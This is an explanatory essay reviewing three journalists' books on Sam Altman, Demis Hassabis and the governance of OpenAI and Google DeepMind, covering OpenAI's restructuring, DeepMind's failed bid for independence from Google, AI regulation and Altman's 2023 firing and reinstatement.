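# Three journalists' books on the leaders of OpenAI and DeepMind, and what they say about those leaders' power

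## The two labs, their governance and the books about their leaders

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis is chief executive of Google DeepMind, which began as an independent London start-up and now belongs to Google. Three reporters have published books about the two men and their labs: Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025). Each book partly describes how a few people came to direct a technology with very wide effects, and how little constrained them.

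Altman grew up in St. Louis and founded a start-up as a young man. He then led Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches new companies, before turning to OpenAI full time. Hassabis came to AI through games and science. He was a child chess prodigy who programmed the best-selling video game Theme Park at 17, according to Edge's *Demis Hassabis*. He then took a computer science degree at Cambridge, ran his own games studio and went back to university for a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience.

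Both labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on what work a system can do, regardless of how it thinks. Google DeepMind sets no such threshold in its description of itself, though it expects AI and ultimately AGI to drive one of the greatest transformations in history.

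In the Charter, OpenAI also says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first). It promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that comes close to AGI before it does. Whether anyone could hold OpenAI's leaders to these promises depends on the company's legal form, which has changed twice.

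### OpenAI's legal structure

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. They and other donors, including the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. A charity of this kind has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose. Someone must be able to enforce that duty in court, so the law of Delaware, where OpenAI registered, makes the state's Attorney General the representative of the people the charity exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

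The founders soon concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. By 2017 they wanted a for-profit arm. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

OpenAI set up the arm in March 2019 as OpenAI LP, which it described as a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit agreed in advance, and everything above the limit belonged to the charity. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

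The charity's board controlled the new company. Under this arrangement, called nonprofit control, a board with a duty to a mission, and none to investors, governs a business that investors have funded. To protect the arrangement, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at once, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts. Everyone who invested or took a job signed papers, headed by a large purple warning box, accepting that the Charter came before their money. The board then had eight members, three of them employees: Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The board and the investors were never fully separate, since Hoffman was a director while his charitable foundation was an investor.

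Microsoft invested that July, after the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI, so the definition of AGI now mattered commercially, which it had not in the Charter. Brockman insisted that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license what it made. The companies' contract came to include a definition of AGI and a process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. In April 2026 they agreed new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took that wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer had any effect.

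The capped-profit structure lasted six and a half years. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* dates the effort to restructure from November 2023, when the charity's board fired Altman and took him back within five days. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the Attorney General of Delaware, opened a review in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, the Attorney General of California. OpenAI announced in 2025 that the charity would stay in control, after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

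The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The charity is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. At closing, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These figures predate February 2026, when Amazon committed to invest up to $50 billion, as Quartz (2026) reported.

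A 26% stake would not normally carry control. The Foundation has control because it also holds a special class of shares, Class N, and the rights attached to those shares do not depend on how much of the company it owns. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out what they allow:

- The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them.
- The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell the company or its material assets, or, with an exception for acquisitions, to create new shares that carry a vote on directors.
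- The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares if it ever chooses to, and these rights would go with them.

The Foundation also kept its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Group's directors may weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside the mission, except on safety and security questions, where they must consider only the mission.

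The membership of the two boards matters more to Altman's position than most of this. The Foundation had eight directors at closing, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the Group's board. The eighth, Kolter, attended the Group's board as an observer without a vote, and OpenAI committed to moving a second director off that board within a year. So if the Group's directors declined to discipline Altman, the Foundation's board could replace them, but it would consist almost entirely of the same people, including Altman. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". California responded with annual training for the shared directors on their duties to each board.

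Critics doubted the arrangement from the start. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said the charity's control "is illusory" because he saw no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Taken literally, this goes too far, since the board did dismiss a chief executive in 2023. But the chief executive's return within the week supports Weissman's view better than the reason Weissman gave. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* objects more narrowly that the new safeguards are weaker than the old ones because profit now has a recognised place in the directors' decisions. Most of the Group's directors must also be independent, but the Group's own board decides who qualifies. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the arrangement in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), calling it the strongest mission-focused governance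 in the industry and crediting the two Attorneys General with improving it.

The charity also gave up potential profits. The profit caps are gone, and all holders now have ordinary shares that rise with the company's value; Altman is reportedly taking none, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the old terms, the charity stood to collect almost everything if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders imagined. It now has its percentage stake, plus a warrant (a right to further shares) that pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the company.

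The Foundation is now very rich on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on its tax filing for 2025, which showed about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, more than any other American charity has. It began that year with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million. Nearly all of its wealth is therefore a holding in the company it is supposed to restrain, so halting an important product could cost the Foundation billions.

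In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed for a possible stock market listing but had not decided on timing, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, which rests on the Class N shares, but it would add many outside shareholders with an interest in the share price.

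### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind's position is much simpler. Hassabis founded the company in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as he recalled in a post for DeepMind (2019). Google bought it in January 2014, its largest European acquisition at the time according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*. The lab became famous for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and later for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google has since merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. No charity controls the lab. Its leaders tried for years to win a degree of legal independence from Google and failed, as Olson recounts at length. Hassabis answers to a parent company that can overrule him on any matter.

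### The three books

Olson writes a column for Bloomberg, and of the three authors only she gives the two labs roughly equal space. Andrew Hill, who organises the Financial Times book prize, summarised her argument for Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*. He said that Altman and Hassabis had a vision of a world-altering technology, and that corporate interests "corralled" them into making a commercial product. Hagey wrote her biography of Altman with his cooperation and based it on more than 200 interviews. Hao wrote without OpenAI's help, and her book is the broadest and the most hostile. It also covers the low-paid workers who label data for AI companies. Hagey's and Hao's books came out on the same day, and Altman commented publicly on the books about him.

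| Book | Author and employer | Published | Main subject | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Supremacy* | Parmy Olson, Bloomberg | 2024 | The rivalry between Altman and Hassabis, and the part played by Microsoft and Google | Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year, 2024 |
| *The Optimist* | Hagey, The Wall Street Journal | 20 May 2025 | Altman's life and career | No major prize; on The Economist's list of the year's best books |
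| *Empire of AI* | Hao, freelance, formerly of MIT Technology Review | 20 May 2025 | OpenAI, and the people and places that supply it | National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction; Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism |

### Who could overrule a lab's leader

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, shares the worry of the labs' critics about concentrated power, presenting the future as a choice between power held by a few and power spread widely. In the sense relevant to these books, a leader's power is unaccountable when no check can in practice restrain it or take it away. A check is a person or body able to overrule the leader. "In practice" is the most important part of this definition, because a right that nobody dares to use, or that others promptly reverse, restrains very little. An AI lab has five possible checks.

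- A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive or refuse to approve a plan. It needs accurate information to do so, and it needs the company to keep working afterwards.
- A parent company or a major investor can replace managers if it owns the business, and can withhold money or computing power if it does not. Google has the first kind of hold over Hassabis. Microsoft appoints none of OpenAI's directors, so its influence on Altman runs through contracts and cash.
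- Staff can refuse to do the work, make their objections public or leave together, and a lab that loses its researchers has little left to run. They can equally well use that threat to protect a leader. OpenAI's employees own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to side with whoever seems likeliest to raise its value.
- A regulator can block a transaction, attach conditions to it or sue. The regulators with the most direct hold on OpenAI's structure have been state Attorneys General, through their authority over charities. California's is entitled to 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or of mission. The memorandum provides for notice and not for a veto, though the Attorney General reserved every other legal right.
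- A court can remove executives, undo a transaction or order a company to hand over money, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case, and brings it in time.

In the largest case so far, Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable trust. He asked the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the charity. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial in May 2026, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had filed too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the trust. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal.

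## Parmy Olson's "Supremacy": how Altman and Hassabis lost the safeguards they had designed

Parmy Olson had already answered the question that Musk's trial left open, arguing in *Supremacy* that Altman and Hassabis both gave up their founding promises mainly because AI is so expensive to build. She told Hendrix (2024), in the interview *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that she saw no "Machiavellian intent" in either man. She said the book was really about governance, and that she would have called it that if such a boring title would sell.

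### The argument from cost

Olson (2025) begins *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of the book, by explaining that Altman and Hassabis both expected AGI to transform society. Both feared letting companies like Google and Microsoft fully control it, because those companies put profit ahead of human welfare, so each man spent years trying unusual ways to organise his lab. But each also wanted to build AGI first, which took more money and computing power than he could find outside the big technology companies. They made deals with those companies, which then rushed AI tools to the public with almost no supervision from regulators. Olson compares the founders with Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse, who competed to supply electricity. Westinghouse's technical standard prevailed, but General Electric was the real winner.

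DeepMind was short of money early on. Its founders needed computers that they could not pay for inside a university, and British investors were reluctant to fund an idea that most scientists still laughed at. Olson told the podcast Keen On America that large technology companies were soon offering DeepMind's researchers two or three times what it could pay. A former executive told Olson he remembered some managers reasoning that they need not worry much about raising money, because AGI would abolish the economy.

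Olson finds the same pattern in later start-ups. Neeva, a search engine that charged a subscription instead of showing advertisements, released an AI tool for summarising results before Google did, but closed within months. Inflection, which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started after leaving Google, raised more than $1.5 billion. It was a public benefit corporation, but that legal form did not stop Microsoft from hiring Suleyman and most of his team. Olson thinks Microsoft probably did this instead of buying the company to avoid the attention of competition regulators.

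All this fits DeepMind better than OpenAI. Olson, in *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, describes Microsoft "gaining control of OpenAI" just as Google tightened its control over DeepMind. But Google owns DeepMind outright, while Microsoft has only a minority stake in OpenAI. OpenAI turned towards products because it needed money, yet the board of its charity could still dismiss Altman, and did, whereas nobody at DeepMind ever held a comparable right against Google.

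### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind's founders first tried to get such a right when they sold the company. They wanted an ethics board, with some independent members, that would have legal control of AGI once DeepMind built it. Facebook offered $800 million, according to Olson, but Mark Zuckerberg rejected the board. Google offered $650 million and agreed to the board.

Olson says the board was never formed, though she has also written of "flimsy ethical boards" that turned out to be a whitewash. techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a copy of a May 2021 report by The Verge, cites an earlier claim in The Economist that the board owned any AGI DeepMind might create. Outsiders never had a clear picture of the board's members or powers, so as a safeguard it depended entirely on the company it was meant to restrain.

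DeepMind's founders got a second chance in 2015, when Google reorganised itself as Alphabet, a holding company whose smaller businesses could operate separately, as the driverless-car company Waymo does. The founders heard that DeepMind could spin out too. They spent years with lawyers designing a new type of company, close to a nonprofit and modelled loosely on the United Nations and non-governmental organisations. It appears in Olson's interviews as both a "global interest corporation" and a "general interest corporation".

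An ethics board of eminent outsiders would have governed the new company. The founders approached people including Barack Obama, Al Gore, and others connected to the United Nations and universities, and some agreed to serve. The founders flew DeepMind's entire staff to Scotland to announce the plan. Google even signed a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal, in which it agreed to give DeepMind $15 billion over ten years.

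Google then refused to give DeepMind the independence it wanted, and Hassabis told staff at a meeting in late April 2021. Olson, then a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, broke the story the following month in *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. Google had told DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense given how much it had spent on the lab, which lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019 alone. A DeepMind spokesperson said the lab had "explored different structures" within Alphabet and still had "operational autonomy". A Google council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's future work.

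DeepMind confirmed in a statement that talks took place, but the $15 billion figure rests on Olson's reporting. If she is right, Google had been ready to pay an average of $1.5 billion a year, more than twice the lab's 2019 loss, so the plan would have covered the lab's costs at their 2019 level. But all the money would have come from Google, and the founders had no way to make Google keep its offer.

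They had also lost their protector, Larry Page, the Google co-founder who arranged the purchase. Page had trusted Hassabis and left him alone, but he had since stepped down as chief executive. Olson does not know which executive delivered the refusal, but she assumes it was Page's successor, Sundar Pichai.

After failing to gain independence from Google, Hassabis gained power inside it when DeepMind merged with Google Brain in April 2023. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as an effort to avoid falling behind. By November 2024, former executives were telling Olson that Hassabis might become Google's next chief executive.

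That forecast has not held up well. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind and became chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) presented the move as a chance to concentrate on science. According to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), employees disagreed about whether it was a promotion or a demotion, and some wondered whether he would eventually leave altogether.

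The lab's staff had meanwhile been fighting Google over defence contracts. Alex Turner, a researcher there, tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, and then resigned. The LessWrong post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, from July 2026, calls this a "cautionary tale", because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing of the kind would happen. If so, Google set aside a second term of the sale.

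### Two portraits of Hassabis

Olson interviewed Hassabis and Altman, and she writes in her note on sources that quotations in the present tense come from her own interviews. Many other people, including former employees of both labs, spoke to her anonymously because they feared repercussions. She also drew heavily on podcasts and other journalists' work.

Olson portrays Hassabis as someone who cares about prestige. He told his engineers that they would measure success by winning two or three Nobel Prizes within ten years, and in 2024 he shared one for AlphaFold. She describes a hierarchical lab where only scientists with doctorates got time with him. A former employee gave a similar account in Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), calling him "known but not seen".

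When Olson asked Hassabis whether AGI still needed the ethics board he had once wanted, he replied that the lab was now mature enough to improve billions of lives, and that Google was a wonderful place. This does not answer the question. Suleyman argued more convincingly that large companies may be more trustworthy than small ones because they have to answer publicly to shareholders and staff. Olson responds that shareholders mostly want revenue to grow every quarter.

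The journalist Sebastian Mallaby had far more of Hassabis's time for *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026). The Wire's *No, the people who are building AI don't know what they are* reports that he spent three years on the book, interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and spoke to over a hundred other people. Mallaby portrays Hassabis as wanting above all to understand intelligence and nature. One LessWrong reviewer, in *Book review*, praised the history but saw an unresolved conflict, because Hassabis thinks of himself as a pure scientist but also identifies with Ender Wiggin. Ender is the boy in Orson Scott Card's novel whose skill at games decides a war between species, and wanting that role means wanting a great deal of power.

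Mallaby's book is not purely flattering, despite his access. Hassabis told him that power "is not for me an interest in and of itself", and The Wire's reviewer sets this against Mallaby's account of how Hassabis quietly forced Suleyman out of the company. In Olson's version, employees alleged bullying, DeepMind hired an outside lawyer to investigate, and Suleyman lost his management role before Google made him a vice-president. Both versions could be true, and either way DeepMind was able to remove a co-founder from its management even though none of its founders could overrule Google.

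Olson's and Mallaby's books broadly agree about Google's role. Digitopoly's *Book review* finds that Mallaby describes the same dependence on Google's money as Olson does, and the same friction between a scientific mission and a commercial one. The reviewer was also alarmed at how few people's preferences decide questions of safety. Mallaby's access adds much more about what Hassabis wanted than about what Google allowed him to have.

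Olson's harshest reviewers raised other objections. In *A new book chronicles the battle over AI, but fails to question*, Hiltzik called her a skilful biographer who was "overly captivated" by AI's potential, and suggested that the technology might fizzle out as the dot-com boom had. Progress since then is evidence against this. He also argued that talk of human extinction distracts people from nearer harms, a point Olson makes herself in her prologue. Publishers Weekly's *Supremacy* noted that the supposed rivals rarely clash directly. This is a fair criticism of how the book is presented, but it doesn't weaken her argument, since in her account each man lost to his own backer.

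Some readers thought Olson had been too kind to the founders. She answered that the last quarter of the book is close to a polemic, and that she had worried about pushing too hard. Still, she likes to compare the big companies to a gravitational field, which is kind to the two men because it suggests that they had no choice. But her closing lines, which Kirkus Reviews' *Supremacy* quotes, show them making a decision, by placing them among innovators who "tweaked their ideals to stay in a race and build power".

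### Whether the safeguards had to fail

When asked whether the labs could ever have kept their original ethics, Olson said that in the world as it is, "maybe that would've always been the inevitable outcome". Several reviewers tend to agree. Wendy Grossman wrote in her netwars review that the founders "fought the money, and the money won". Digitopoly's reviewer found it hard to imagine DeepMind taking any other path, because few British investors would fund something so expensive and strange.

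The same reviewer points to public funding as an alternative. America's National Science Foundation gave Fei-Fei Li half a million dollars in 2009 for ImageNet, the image collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks, while Britain's research funder gave Hassabis nothing. A grant of that size might have helped DeepMind at the start, but it would have covered less than a day of the lab's losses in 2019.

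So the founders probably needed a rich backer, but that did not mean they had to lose the safeguards. Google signed the term sheet before it changed its mind, and the outcome might have been different if Page had still been in charge. The order of events also mattered. DeepMind's founders sold the company before they negotiated for independence, so Google already owned everything they were asking for. OpenAI gave its charity control before it took Microsoft's money, and the charity still has a weaker form of that control, though Altman's return after he was fired showed how hard it is to use.

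Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, is another counterexample. In 2024 Olson doubted how long it could stay independent. It has taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, but at the end of 2026 neither owns it. It still depends on large companies for computing power, so her argument about cost applies to it too. But a lab's leaders have more freedom when they depend on a supplier than when a parent company owns the lab.

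### Regulation since 2024

In November 2024 Olson told Hendrix that there was "no proper regulatory oversight" of AI, "not yet anyway". She had gone further in her own summary of the book, writing that no laws regulated AI except the European Union's AI Act, which had yet to take full effect.

This is no longer true. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Outsiders will learn more about what the labs are doing under both laws, but the penalties are small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue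 for the smallest company covered. Olson had already dismissed much larger fines on technology companies as "speeding tickets".

The federal government has gone further, on a weaker legal basis. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), contrasted this with a June executive order that offered only a voluntary framework for early government access to models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. A regulator therefore overruled a leading lab on its most important products for nineteen days, but it used a power designed for controlling exports, which gives other labs little idea of when to expect the same treatment.

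Olson had hoped that the EU's AI Act would have real effect by August 2026, but an amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Her complaint holds up better on her book's subject, which is who controls the labs. The new state laws concern disclosure and safety procedures, and the Commerce Department's order concerned two models. None of these measures would have made Google give DeepMind an independent board. Hassabis himself wants more regulation. In July 2026 he called for a Frontier AI Standards Body within the US government, similar to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is private and funded by the brokers, so much would depend on how closely the new body followed its model.

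## Keach Hagey's "The Optimist": Altman's rise and his failed removal

OpenAI's directors had the right that DeepMind's founders never won from Google, and in November 2023 they used it to dismiss Altman. In *The Optimist*, Hagey explains in detail why they did so and why the dismissal lasted less than a week. She also finds similar complaints about him throughout his career, from his first company on.

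Reports differ on how many interviews Hagey did for the book. The lower figure is more than 200, while *OpenAI Saga Part 4*, an enthusiastic blog post, gives more than 250. She interviewed Altman himself. Her account of the firing appeared in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025, two months before the book. That article drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*.

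### Loopt, Y Combinator and the contest with Musk

Altman started Loopt, a social network that showed users where their friends were, while he was an undergraduate at Stanford. Y Combinator invested in it. Hagey reports that much of Loopt's senior management complained to the board that Altman "sometimes said things that weren't true", and that a dozen senior leaders later called for a new chief executive. Despite these complaints, he narrowly kept his job. Publishers Weekly connects this episode with an allegation that in 2009 he helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code. Loopt was in poor shape by the time it was sold in 2012.

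Hagey also writes that Altman himself raised the obvious privacy risks of Loopt's app, which tracked people. He presented Loopt as the company that took those risks seriously, and went to Washington to suggest that lawmakers regulate early, with Loopt's help. Transformer's joint review of Hagey's and Hao's books finds this strikingly similar to OpenAI's later lobbying. A company that helps write its own rules has some influence over the regulator that is supposed to restrain it.

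The evidence from Y Combinator is weaker. Its co-founder Jessica Livingston was "surprised and hurt" to learn how much time Altman was spending on OpenAI while he ran her firm, and reportedly did not speak to him for years. That suggests neglect more than dishonesty. Another partner told Hagey that Altman is a moral person who tries to do the right thing, but that he avoids conflict, communicates poorly and sometimes moves so quickly "that he breaks trust".

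Sutskever later told OpenAI's directors that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and setting people against each other. In a sworn deposition, published on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had heard this from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not investigate the claim himself or check it with Lightcap.

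Altman's contest with Musk fits the pattern less well. Both men wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report Altman's testimony that Musk repeatedly tried to have his company Tesla absorb the lab. Altman also recalled that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Sutskever, who had little reason by then to help Altman, testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

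OpenAI's founders once refused to give Musk control, and they lost him as their main donor. Altman said that one reason for starting OpenAI was that no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He took over the lab after Musk left, and the board kept its power to remove him.

### What the directors learned in 2023

The board's ability to use that power depended on who sat on it. In an interview recounted in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Hagey said there had been "a year-long power struggle" over the seats. The investor Shivon Zilis, the former congressman Will Hurd and Reid Hoffman all left the board in 2023 and were not replaced. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, counts all three as Altman's allies and considers Altman's failure to replace them an extraordinary mistake.

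Six directors remained. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research centre; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Dismissing Altman required a majority, so the independent directors needed an employee to join them.

According to Hagey, Sutskever and Murati set Altman's removal in motion, though many people had assumed that the independent directors did. Murati complained to the directors about what she called Altman's toxic management. Brockman reported to her but went to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. When she raised such problems with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she promised not to share her criticisms with the board. Sutskever complained that Altman had promised both him and another researcher,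 Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research, and the company lost months of work as a result.

The directors also had complaints of their own. In Hagey's account, Altman misled them or kept things from them on several occasions:

- He said that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner found that it had approved only one.
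- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without that safety board's approval. An independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it, as Windows Central recounts.
- He did not tell the directors in advance that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT.
- He personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies, and had not told them. He said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons.
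- He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board because of an article Toner had written. McCauley had said no such thing.

The last of these is the most serious, because directors cannot easily act together if they cannot trust what they hear about one another. Altman did have a real grievance, since Toner's article had criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her. But that does not excuse inventing another director's support for her removal.

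Transformer's reviewer finds that Hao's *Empire of AI* confirms almost all of this and is harsher. Hao reports that several senior executives described Altman's behaviour as abuse and manipulation, and that he seems to have lied even while the directors were confronting him about lying. In her view, he was gradually limiting what the board could see so that it could never restrain him.

### The firing and the return

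After hearing Sutskever's concerns, the independent directors asked him for screenshots. He sent the three of them a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He did not send it to Altman, because he thought if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

This secrecy let the directors reach a decision but left them with almost no allies. On Friday 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman with a few minutes' notice and removed Brockman from the board. Microsoft also had little warning. In public, the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

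The directors made Murati interim chief executive and counted on her support, but did not tell her why they had removed Altman. They stayed quiet in public largely to protect her as their source, but as Mowshowitz points out, this cannot explain why they kept their reasons from her. Without a convincing explanation, staff had little reason to accept the decision. Brockman and Pachocki resigned the same day, and Murati soon turned against the directors.

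OpenAI's executives warned the board that unless Altman came back, the company would be destroyed, which would go against its mission. Toner answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled the exchange in his deposition and thought she had put it even more directly. Her answer was defensible in principle, because the directors' duty was to the mission, not the company's survival, but it gave employees another reason to fear for their jobs.

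By Sutskever's account, the directors also talked briefly that weekend with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were more receptive. The talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday the board chose another chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch.

Microsoft had no vote on the board and no right to reinstate anyone, but on Monday it offered Altman, Brockman and several colleagues jobs in a new AI research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors did. Microsoft's offer made the threat much more credible, since Altman now had somewhere to rebuild the lab. These events support Olson's argument about the power of rich backers better than OpenAI's formal structure does.

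Employees also had money at stake, because the firing had endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But many may have signed the letter simply because they trusted Altman more than directors who would not explain themselves.

Sutskever signed the letter too, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. The board had now lost the vote that gave it a majority, and within two days it agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

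The charity's legal power had worked as its founders intended, and no court or regulator overturned the decision to remove Altman. The directors reversed it because the staff and the main investor could leave them in charge of an almost empty company. Altman used to say publicly that the board's power to fire him was important. Mowshowitz concludes that this power now means very little in practice. He also thinks OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if events had gone differently and Altman had not threatened to destroy the company.

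### WilmerHale's review and the silence of former staff

The new board gave the investigation to a committee of Taylor and Summers, who hired the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 they announced that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board, which also added three new directors.

This is the best formal evidence in Altman's favour, but the finding is narrow, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that WilmerHale had produced no written report for release, so outsiders cannot tell which of the incidents its lawyers confirmed. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board under the deal that restored Altman, and a finding against him would have reopened that deal. Sutskever,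 whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

A separate dispute began in May 2024, when OpenAI's terms for departing staff became public. The company had asked them to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their equity. The agreements also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. Altman said he had not known about the provision on equity, and critics accused him of lying.

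Hagey and Hao differ more on this episode than on the firing. Transformer's reviewer complains that Hagey is too quick to let Altman have the last word, and praises Hao for presenting the episode as another of Altman's lies. Even on the more charitable reading, Altman did not know how his company was silencing former employees. They are among the few people who can tell directors, regulators and reporters what happens inside a lab, and many would have had to give up a large part of their pay to do so.

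### The evidence in Musk v. Altman

Lawyers in Musk's lawsuit questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025 and read him sentences from Hagey's article. He confirmed that he had been waiting until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman, and said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Hagey had also written that he expected employees to cheer, but he said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

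The error is small, but Sutskever also said he had not spoken to Hagey for the article. So at least in that piece, her descriptions of what he felt came from other people.

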